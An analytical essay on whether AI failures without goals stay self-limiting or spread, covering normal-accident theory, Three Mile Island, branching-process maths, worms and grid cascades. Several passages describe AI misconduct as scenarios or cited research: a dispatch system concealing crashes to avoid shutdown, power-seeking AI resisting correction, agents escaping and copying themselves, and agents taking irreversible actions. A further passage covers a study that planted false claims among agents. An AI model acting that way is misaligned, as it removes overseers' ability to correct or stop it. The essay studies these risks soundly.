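# Self-limiting and self-propagating failures in AI systems without goals

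## What it means for an AI failure to have no goal behind it

Some AI failures are malfunctions, in which software does the wrong thing and keeps doing it. Others come from software that pursues an outcome its users did not want. The difference affects how much damage a failure can do, because a malfunction does not react to people trying to stop it.

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) describes an invented but plausible malfunction. A company updates its driverless taxis to brake for any human face close to the windshield. Then city buses start carrying posters for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The vision system classifies the printed face as a pedestrian, and the taxis stop short whenever they are near one of the buses, causing thousands of collisions. The program repeats the same harmful action in city after city, but the braking ends if the bus companies take down the posters or the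 firm withdraws the update, and nothing in the taxis works against either remedy.

Suppose the same firm has a dispatch system that is instructed to maximise completed rides and can forecast the effects of its own commands. If it forecasts that engineers will switch it off after a certain number of crashes, and that a shutdown means fewer rides, then concealing crashes from the engineers scores better than reporting them. Here the attempt to stop the harm changes what the system does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes much the same distinction between passive and adversarial harm.

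### What "without goals" covers

A *goal-directed system* is one that chooses actions because it predicts they will bring about some outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test, which a system passes if it would act differently when its actions had different effects and it had some way of finding that out. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit passes, since it would charge different prices if its customers cared more about price. A rock that blocks a pipe fails because, even if it is exactly the right size to stop the water, it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

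Their worked example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse has a 0.75 probability of reaching the side it chooses, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left, which is the evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese.

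A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, because the training process adapts to a changed world while the finished system, with its parameters frozen, generally does not. A finished system can therefore lack goals even if the process that made it had one.

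Simple automation is the easy case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimises. Under these definitions, a thermostat would be a device. The paper uses Bayes' rule to estimate from behaviour alone how probable each description is, so the boundary is a matter of degree.

Predictive models can also fail without a goal. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a power company's software forecasts profits and follows a fixed rule to start or stop plants based on those forecasts. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge surplus of electricity into a public feed. This makes the forecast wrong, and within seconds the software shuts down several major plants, cutting power to a whole region.

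Language-model agents are harder to place. These are programs in which a model like the one behind ChatGPT can also send email, run commands and manage files. On the *deflationary view*, AI systems have no real minds, beliefs or goals, whatever their behaviour suggests. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a well-known version of this view. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word given the words so far, and a chatbot built on it plays whatever character the conversation makes likely. In their example, someone playing twenty questions asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the player has the chatbot generate that answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well, because it never had an object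 in mind. They argue that there is likewise no agenda behind the character. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) adds that the randomness in picking each word does not amount to choice.

This view suggests looking at what agents lack when they fail, since these gaps can exist without a hostile aim. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) does so for a group of deployed agents that could install software and change their own configuration. The agents had no coherent representation of whom they served, and they took irreversible actions without recognising the limits of their competence. Their models also received instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable way to distinguish an owner's order from a sentence in a stranger's email.

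Philosophers disagree about whether the deflationary view is right. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentions people attribute to them, while *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many standard accounts of belief and desire allow language agents to have both. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the two main deflationary arguments, which are that the models' apparent abilities break down when the task changes slightly, and that the way the models came about explains their behaviour without assuming a mind. They judge that neither argument is conclusive. For instance, a model that miscounts the letter r in "strawberry" may do so only because it receives text in chunks rather than letters.

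Even if the deflationists are right, their view does not by itself settle whether a system will plan around a shutdown. Shanahan and colleagues point out that science fiction is full of AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, so a suitable prompt can lead a chatbot to play one. Once the chatbot has email and web tools, they concede, the difference between playing at self-preservation and actually acting to preserve itself looks "a little moot". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) likewise defines agency by function and leaves inner experience aside. A system without a mind can therefore still be goal-directed. Anyone who argues that accidents without goals stay small must show not only that the system has no mind, but also that nothing involved in the failure picks actions for their predicted results.

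### Containment, and the ways a failure grows

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* defines containment as the gas-tight shell around a reactor that confines radioactive material after an accident. In AI and software, *containment* means any barrier, procedure or shutdown that keeps a failure from growing or spreading. Examples include a spending limit on an automated account and a night-shift operator with the authority to shut the system down.

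How much containment a failure needs depends on how it grows. A *self-limiting failure* stops growing without intervention, because it runs out of material or reach or because existing barriers hold. A *runaway process* is an automated process that keeps doing harm at its source until someone stops it, but does not cause the same failure elsewhere. A *self-propagating failure* is worse, because each affected part can cause the same failure in further parts, just as each infected patient can infect others. The reproduction number, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes, measures how fast it multiplies.

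The number of failures is a poor guide to whether a fault is spreading from one system to another. The taxis that collided all got the fault from the same update, and none passed it to another. This makes the collisions a common-cause failure, however many cars are involved, though they might look like an epidemic on a map.

### Normal accidents

A failure with no goal can still get through barriers built to stop it. The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies hazardous systems along two dimensions.

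Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* describes systems along two dimensions. The first is *interactive complexity*, the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that nobody anticipated. A fault in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end, but faults can interact this way in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little time or slack to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. In such a system, two or more small failures can combine in a way that defeats the safeguards and confuses the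 operators, and the trouble then spreads before anyone has understood it. Perrow calls this a *normal accident* because the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may be very rare.

The theory grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open while the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument showed the water level over the core. The operators thought the system was in danger of filling up, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and more than half of it melted. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before and the fourth of which was in a newly installed safety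 device. He thinks the staff would have handled any one of them easily.

A failure can get past safeguards even when nothing is trying to defeat them. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training in response to misleading readings, and in doing so they removed a protection themselves.

Perrow's theory is less alarming about catastrophes than its reputation suggests. The gas leak at Bhopal in India killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, but Perrow does not class it as a normal accident because the people in charge had made large, avoidable mistakes. Hundreds of chemical plants had the same potential for decades, but only one such disaster happened. The US government counted 17 domestic releases over 20 years that could have been as bad, but in each case some other condition was missing, such as a nearby population with no warning. Perrow took similar comfort from the year 2000,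 when many computers mishandled the new date. Some cash machines and traffic lights failed, but the failures stayed isolated. People had done extensive repairs beforehand, so this was not a clean test, and it is also a quarter of a century old.

High reliability theory, a rival to Perrow's normal accident theory, studies organisations that run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident, and credits constant training, redundancy and a strong safety culture. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) describe the debate and report a sensible reply to Perrow, that an accident matters little in practice if it is inevitable only over a period longer than the system's working life. They still expect AI to make normal accidents more common, because AI components make a system harder for its operators to understand. They also found some degree of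 malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures.

Better models will not necessarily prevent these failures, because an accurate component can still be part of a dangerous system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for a classifier's accuracy, argues that AI developers often confuse making a system work better with making it safe.

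### Severe, civilizational and permanent harm

The Three Mile Island accident was severe but recoverable. It destroyed a reactor, and the clean-up took until 1993. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people living around the plant received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

*Civilizational scale* is far beyond this. It means harm that threatens the functioning or survival of human society worldwide. The word "catastrophic" doesn't reliably indicate harm on this scale, because its thresholds vary so much. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the state's law on the most powerful AI models, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Even the lowest estimate of Bhopal's death toll is about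 eighty times that number, yet the disaster never endangered human society as a whole. The U.S. Code comes much closer, defining global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for widespread harm that affects around a tenth of the world's population but still allows eventual recovery. One of its examples is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe.

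Permanent harm is a separate matter again. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, who hold that AI could bring about catastrophe without consciousness or hostility, distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never rebuild, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future. They insist that evidence for one level of harm is not evidence for the next. Their formula for the probability of a permanent outcome that arrives by way of a catastrophe is

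P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q),

where Q is the probability that humanity, once the catastrophe has happened, avoids all three. Someone who shows that a software fault could black out a continent has said something about the first factor, at most. For the second they would have to explain why the survivors could not repair the grid.

The formula leaves out permanent harm that involves no catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for it. For example, people might hand over one decision after another to automated systems, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer realistically take those decisions back.

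## The argument that accidents without an agent stay bounded

The braking taxis had no way to resist a repair. It is tempting to generalise from cases like theirs and conclude that an accident with no agent behind it can never threaten civilization. Set out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. An accident has a limited supply of whatever keeps it going, such as energy, access to other systems, or parts that can fail in the same way.
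2. The barriers around it hold unless something finds the gaps in them.
3. An accident contains nothing that searches for gaps.
4. Therefore an accident can do only as much harm as its supply allows inside the barriers, and this falls short of civilizational scale.

Premise 1 needs to be stronger for the conclusion to follow. The supply within an accident's reach must be too small to do civilizational harm, because a limited supply can still be enormous, as the world's stock of nuclear weapons is.

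### Random faults and intelligent opponents

Security engineers have long relied on the idea behind premise 3. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authenticate transactions. People routinely find bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, even though a typical protocol has only two to five messages. The paper attributes this to a hostile opponent who can alter the messages at will. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random. Engineers have built plenty of critical software that copes with random failures. An adversary is harder to handle because they can repeatedly make things fail in the worst way at the worst moment.

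A search can get past barriers that would stop almost all random faults. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, each of which lets through one random fault in a hundred. The chance that a fault gets past all three is one in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). An intruder who attacks the barriers one at a time, has the same one-in-a-hundred chance at each attempt, and keeps any progress made needs about 100 attempts per barrier on average, or 300 in all.

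An opponent can also react. In 1950, in a passage that *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* reproduces, the mathematician Norbert Wiener asked whether the disorder a scientist fights is a Manichaean devil, a contrary force opposed to order, or an Augustinian one, which is merely the absence of order. An Augustinian devil cannot react, and whatever the scientist has learned about it stays true.

The contrast still appears in AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) should adopt the habits of nuclear regulators, who require several layers of defence and continual audits of the assumptions behind a safety case. It adds that alignment work must also deal with an adversarial element that nuclear engineering largely does not face.

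### Three versions that stop short of a cap

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts the harm a power-seeking AI could do with the harm from ordinary accidents. Its main concern is that a capable system that makes plans and understands the wider world would find power useful for almost any objective, and would therefore try to gain and keep it. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage "remains passive". Nuclear contamination may be hard to remove or contain, but it is not "*trying* to spread" and does not resist the clean-up.

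Carlsmith argues that AI systems that do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and that they will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to explain how people could fail to "notice, contain, and correct the problem" in time to prevent an existential catastrophe.

This is a difference in kind, and it sets no maximum on the damage. Carlsmith is writing about existential catastrophe, so a disaster that killed millions but left humanity able to recover would be consistent with the passage. The possible damage also depends on how much power people have given the system. A program that controls a continent's electricity supply could do great damage without trying to get more power.

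Carlsmith's dividing line also puts some systems with goals on the passive side. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans its moves in pursuit of an objective, but it models only the board, so it cannot consider what would happen if someone switched it off. A footnote discusses the difficult cases of pathogens, computer viruses and "grey goo", the hypothetical swarm of self-copying machines. Carlsmith accepts that these are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than contamination is, because they are optimised for self-replication. Carlsmith is right that they too lack the relevant agency and intelligence, but a virus can infect a million people without either.

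*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. The paper divides the risks into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends, and misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm without the system knowing that it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

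Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan for two reasons. First, when there is no adversary, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce the risk, and it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Second, where adversaries are a concern, defences strong enough to stop them should also stop mistakes. Shah and colleagues therefore expect that "severe harm from AI mistakes will be significantly less likely than misuse or misalignment".

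The point about adversaries is weaker than it sounds, because some defences check only who is acting. For example, a lock that keeps out burglars doesn't stop an employee with a key from leaving the gas on.

"Significantly less likely" is a claim about relative probability and sets no upper limit on the damage. Shah and colleagues name two settings in which a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. One is research, where an AI system might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. They suggest this could have happened with mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, if scientists had not already warned about it. The other is the military, where competition could push commanders to deploy AI despite extreme stakes. One of their proposed remedies is to ban AI from situations in which a few actions could cause severe harm, which would be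 unnecessary if the damage from accidents were naturally limited.

Their category of mistakes also excludes some failures without a goal, so the reassuring estimate does not cover them. If a loan-scoring program is biased against a minority, they class that as misalignment, because the cause lies in the program or its training, even though the program isn't scheming against anyone. They class harm that builds up slowly across many organisations as structural.

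In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view of accidents by considering incentives. They give the companies that build and deploy AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to provide enough incentive in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps. Many of their proposed safeguards come from ordinary engineering. A circuit breaker adds a barrier by halting operations when some measure crosses a safety threshold. The principle of least privilege cuts the supply by giving a program access only to what its task requires.

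They also expect the harm from accidents to be mainly local, so they compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons, but there was no such race for nuclear power, which met a powerful backlash in many countries because people felt its safety problems locally.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge three ways this argument could fail. Competition might be so intense that firms neglect safety. An AI agent might escape and copy itself, though they count that as misalignment rather than an accident. The company responsible might also be so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it". Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophically widespread data loss. They see that much concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself. They exclude military AI from their analysis.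 On their account, accidents stay local because many separate firms and agencies run separate systems, and that could change.

### What the industrial record supports

The record of industrial accidents is the best evidence that the damage from accidents without an agent is limited. In two centuries of industry there have been boiler explosions, mine disasters, meltdowns and poisonous gas leaks, and none of them has threatened human society worldwide.

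The number of years without a civilizational accident is fairly weak evidence on its own. If the chance of such an accident were 1.5% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through 200 years without one (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be around to study a record that ended in extinction.

How the accidents ended is more informative, and it matches what we would expect from premises 1 and 2. The gas at Bhopal could not turn other chemical plants into sources of more gas. At Three Mile Island, several barriers failed, but one still kept the public's radiation doses low.

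People also learn from accidents, but only when they can tell what caused them. Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that once competed by cutting corners on safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Firms did this because other people bore the costs, and they stopped once regulation made them pay. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same forces in self-driving cars. Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. Their counterexample is social media, where it is hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm, so neither the market nor regulators have corrected the companies in the same way.

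Defenders can also adapt to a passive hazard, which can't adapt in response. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes the response to internet worms, programs that spread through networks and caused billions of dollars in damage. Developers improved browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, distributed fixes more effectively and paid outsiders to report flaws. These measures worked even though attackers kept writing new attacks. A leak from a worn valve doesn't adapt to an engineer's repairs, so the same effort ought to achieve more against accidents. The essay acknowledges that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

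People can learn from a first failure only if someone survives it. Shah and colleagues recommend "observe and mitigate" for most risks but reject it for severe harm. They give the example of Manhattan Project scientists who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The scientists could not risk an experiment, so they had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Trial and error can make ordinary accidents rarer, but people learn little from it about the worst possible accident unless smaller accidents of the same kind happen first.

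*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses from a single incident seem to be rising. In 2022 the notable case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 it was a lawsuit against Google in which a solar company, Wolf River Electric, alleged that false claims by an AI search feature had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

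Two lawsuits are too few to show a trend, and both losses are tiny on the scale of civilization. But the paper warns that losses could become heavy-tailed, with rare, extreme events accounting for most of the expected cost. Spreading the risk over many customers would then stop working, because one loss could exceed all the others combined. Even a long run of small claims would be poor evidence of how large a claim could get.

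### People can supply the missing agency

Another reply to Carlsmith is that people can do the planning instead of the AI system. Suppose an intelligence agency has software that is very good at breaking into networks and writing propaganda but makes no plans. Staff choose the targets, decide when to stay hidden and work out how to respond to the other side. This division of labour worked for Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. The program had no aims, and people spent years planning the operation. If a capable system directed by a determined person is enough to cause a catastrophe, one could happen before any AI system seeks power for itself.

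This reply may well be right, but it does not refute the argument about accidents. The agency's staff search for gaps and change their methods when a barrier holds, so premise 3 is false in this case. The case is an attack, and the argument covers only failures in which nobody does this. A counterexample would have to reach the same size with no one steering it. The reply does refute the looser idea that an AI system is safe as long as it has no goals.

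### Where the argument could break

Premise 3, that nothing searches for gaps, would be false if some process could find gaps without having a goal. Such a process would have to try many variations and keep the ones that get through. Evolution does this, and evolved programs have got past barriers set by their designers.

Even if the premise is true of every accident, it may apply to fewer AI systems over time. Grey and Segerie think economic pressure favours goal-directed systems, because a customer would rather say "increase customer satisfaction" than spell out each step. A company might therefore start with a tool that can only malfunction and end up with one that works around obstacles.

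Premise 2, that barriers hold unless something finds the gaps, is the easiest to challenge. The one-in-a-million figure for three barriers assumed a single fault and barriers that fail independently. If a million machines each produce one such fault a day, an average of one fault a day will get through all three barriers without anything searching for gaps. If a flood can knock out every barrier at once, the chance for a single fault could be as high as one in a hundred. A counterexample would be a failure that got past its barriers through repetition or a shared weakness, or one that moved faster than anybody could respond.

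*Regulating for Normal AI Accidents* argues that AI is prone to this last kind of trouble because even narrow applications often run in opaque, tightly coupled networks, where errors can cascade rapidly and are hard to contain or even detect in time. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a restriction already in place can block an action before anyone has detected the danger. A spending limit, for example, works no matter how fast an error spreads, while a night-shift operator might react too late.

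People can also remove a barrier themselves, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the cooling water. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares that accident with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and concludes that an organisation can follow all its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe.

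Premise 1, that the supply is limited, can fail in two ways. The supply may already be vast, so that the accident only has to set it off, as a false alarm might do with nuclear missiles on alert. Or the failure may add to its own supply as it grows. Unlike a fire that only burns its fuel and so must go out, a computer worm turns every computer it infects into another source of infection.

Even then, the supply of machines a worm can infect is limited. A worm that exploits a flaw in one operating system cannot infect machines that run another, and it could reach every vulnerable computer in the world without ending civilization. Someone who wanted to refute the whole argument with a worm would have to show that each infected machine infects more than one other on average, and that losing the machines within its reach would be a civilizational disaster.

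## How to tell whether a failure will die out or spread

A computer worm can keep spreading only if each infected machine infects more than one other on average. The same threshold applies to any self-propagating failure. It comes from the *branching process*, a model that Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed in the nineteenth century to study how family names die out. In this model, each failure directly causes a random number of further failures, independently of the others. The average of that number is the reproduction number, R. Each new failure does the same, and the cascade ends when none of the latest failures causes another.

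### When R is below 1

Suppose a cascade starts with a single failure. On average it causes R others, those cause R² between them, the next generation numbers R³, and so on. If R is below 1, these terms shrink, and the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The expected total is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. A small increase in R adds far more failures near the threshold. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the expected total, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 raises it from about 9 to 100.

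Individual cascades vary widely around this average. To find out how widely, we need the probability that one failure directly causes no others, or one, or two. The usual choice is the Poisson distribution. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, explain that it is a good approximation when a failure has a small and roughly equal chance of setting off each of many other components. The total number of failures, N, then follows the Borel distribution:

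P(N = n) = e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

At R = 0.9, about 41% of cascades stop at the first failure. Only about 1.7% reach 100 failures or more, but they account for roughly a third of all failures. An engineer who watched 20 cascades would have about a 70% chance of seeing none that large.

At exactly R = 1, every cascade still dies out, but the expected number of failures is infinite. For large n, the probability of exactly n failures follows a power law, close to n^(−3/2)/√(2π). The chance of at least n failures is then about 0.8/√n, or 8% for 100 failures and 0.8% for 10,000, so a cascade a hundred times larger is only ten times less likely. Just below R = 1, the probabilities follow nearly the same curve up to a certain size, around 200 failures at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99, and then fall much faster.

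This is why a process whose failures are almost always small can also produce rare, very large ones. We should expect a long list of minor incidents whether or not very large ones are possible.

### When R is above 1

A cascade can still die out by luck when R is above 1, because the first few failures may happen to cause no others. Call the probability of this q. The cascade dies out if every chain started by the first failure dies out, and with Poisson numbers this gives

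q = e^(−R(1 − q)).

An incident has about a 42% chance of dying out when R = 1.5 and a 20% chance when R = 2. A few incidents that died out are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. At R = 1.5, three separate incidents would all die out about 7% of the time.

A cascade that survives this early stage grows until it runs short of things to infect. Suppose there are M vulnerable systems, each equally likely to be hit, and a fraction z of them eventually fails. A given system escapes only if all zM failures miss it. Each failure hits it with probability R/M, so the chance of escape is (1 − R/M)^(zM), which is close to e^(−Rz). The fraction that fails is therefore

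z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

At R = 1.5 the failure reaches 58% of the vulnerable systems, and at R = 2 it reaches 80%. A self-propagating failure eventually stops on its own, but by then it has reached most of the vulnerable systems.

In a small experiment reported in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted a false claim in one of six AI agents, all running the model grok-4.3, and counted how many of its direct contacts adopted it. The average was 0.67 when each agent had links to two others, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. The average rose because the agent had more contacts, while the share of contacts that adopted the claim stayed at a third.

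With five links, the average was well above 1, yet the claim reached only a third of the other agents in completed trials. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability and adopted the claim only if the colleague's report was rated higher. Only two of the six had sources rated low enough for that, so the claim soon stopped spreading. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested instruction-following. It doesn't measure how readily agents adopt each other's mistakes in ordinary work.

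Cutting links lowers R, but agents also use links to check each other. In a theoretical model from the same paper, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90% of the time. At one illustrative rate of passing on errors, R reaches 1 at 25 neighbours, so networks with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent are accurate enough and keep R below 1. If agents are twice as likely to adopt an error, R is 1.28 at 16 neighbours, and no network meets both requirements. At the original rate, R is 0.64 with 16 neighbours, but nearly 5% of simulated errors still reached seven or more agents.

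These results assume that every extra link carries as much traffic as the existing ones. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, adding links leaves R unchanged.

### Speed, and the Slammer worm

R contains no information about time. A failure that takes a month to cause the next one gives people a chance to step in, and one that takes seconds may not, even if R is the same. If the number of failures doubles every d minutes and people need T minutes to respond, the failure grows by a factor of

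2^(T/d)

before anyone stops it. The Code Red worm, which infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes. An hour's delay in responding would have let it grow about threefold.

The Slammer worm, released on 25 January 2003, spread about a hundred times faster than Code Red. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which a patch was already available. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains why it spread so fast. The whole program was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, so an infected machine could send copies to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address before it could send itself.

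Early on, each copy of Slammer sent about 4,000 packets a second. At least 75,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one packet in 57,000 would reach one. Each copy would therefore infect a new machine about every 14 seconds, and since new copies started sending immediately, the total should have doubled about every 10 seconds. CAIDA (2003), an internet research group that helped track the worm, measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one second.

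Slammer took up to 10 minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines. If the number of infected machines had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have grown from one to 75,000 in about 2 minutes and 18 seconds, or just over 16 doublings.

The worm slowed partly because it ran short of new machines to infect, as the final-size equation describes, and more and more packets landed on machines that already had it. Congestion slowed it sooner. The copies competed for the same connections, and after about three minutes they were sending a combined 55 million packets a second and could send few more. Some networks shut down under the load. According to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, growth fitted the simple doubling model for about the first 40 seconds. Moore pointed out on a network operators' mailing list that the count starts from a well-connected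 machine. If the first infected machine was on a slow home connection, it might have needed up to an hour to find the next one.

Within an hour, many network operators had blocked the type of traffic that Slammer used, which was quick by ordinary standards. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because the worm had already reached almost every machine it could. The operators were also lucky that little else used that type of traffic. Moore and colleagues note that if Slammer had travelled over ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm. They conclude that only automatic defences could work against a worm this fast.

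Slammer disrupted airlines, cash machines and an emergency call centre near Seattle, but it carried no code to destroy data. A person wrote it and chose the flaw it exploited, but once released, it could not change its method. Its author's mistakes in the random-number generator left many copies unable to reach large parts of the internet. It still spread because different copies covered different parts.

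### Failures that start everywhere at once

The branching model assumes that failures pass from one system to another, but in a common-cause failure they don't need to. If one shared source disables m systems at once, the expected total is m/(1 − R), which is still m when R is zero. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, for example, a single faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers, and isolating those computers from each other would not have prevented any of the crashes.

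The difference shows up in teams of AI agents. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave such teams questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They arranged the agents in six ways, including a chain, a vote and a debate, and ran each arrangement on three versions of the language model Qwen. When they put a factual error into the information that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, and one team's accuracy fell from 38% to 8%. When they put the error into just one agent's input, average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

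A team of agents can often outvote or correct one misinformed member. It has much more trouble when every member has read the same false statement, because no member has the correct version to compare it with. If all the agents rely on the same database, a low R measured by planting an error in one agent is therefore weak evidence that an error in the database would die out.

### What power-grid records show

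Some of the best measurements of R for failures with no goal come from power grids. Ian Dobson, an electrical engineer, has spent years measuring R from utilities' records of automatic shutoffs of high-voltage transmission lines. When one line shuts off, it can put more load on the remaining lines and make further outages more likely.

Utility logs record the time of each line outage to the nearest minute, but usually not which outage led to which. Dobson and his co-authors therefore group outages by time. If more than an hour passes without one, the next outage starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new stage. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) applied this rule to 8,864 outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years, and divided the number of outages in each stage by the number in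 the stage before.

| Stage | Outages | Outages per outage in the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 6,254 | – |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 227 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 |

Averaged over all stages, the ratio was 0.29, far below the threshold. Ren and Dobson found a similar value, 0.25, in a smaller grid of about 200 lines. On these figures alone, the grid looks very safe, since each initial outage leads to an average of only about 1.4 outages in total (1/(1 − 0.29)).

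But the ratio R rises as a cascade goes on and levels off at around 0.75. Most cascades stop at once, so the overall average mostly reflects the early stages, when the grid is still healthy. A cascade that has lasted several stages is much more likely to continue than a new one. Dobson and Carreras found that a branching model with these rising values matched the observed distribution of cascade sizes well, including its heavy tail. They also calculated that lowering R in the early stages prevents large cascades more effectively than lowering it later.

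Grid operators already do much to stop outages early. Equipment that disconnects faulty lines acts in under a minute, and *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) reports that 93% of the outage patterns on this timescale involved only one line, both in the Pacific Northwest and in New York. Over longer periods, *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) reports that 84% of the 6,687 cascades in 14 years of records never got past the first stage.

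When outages did continue, the next one was beyond the neighbouring lines in 60% of cases, and half of the steps from one outage to the next covered more than 100 miles of line. A barrier around the first failure would not have contained most of this spread.

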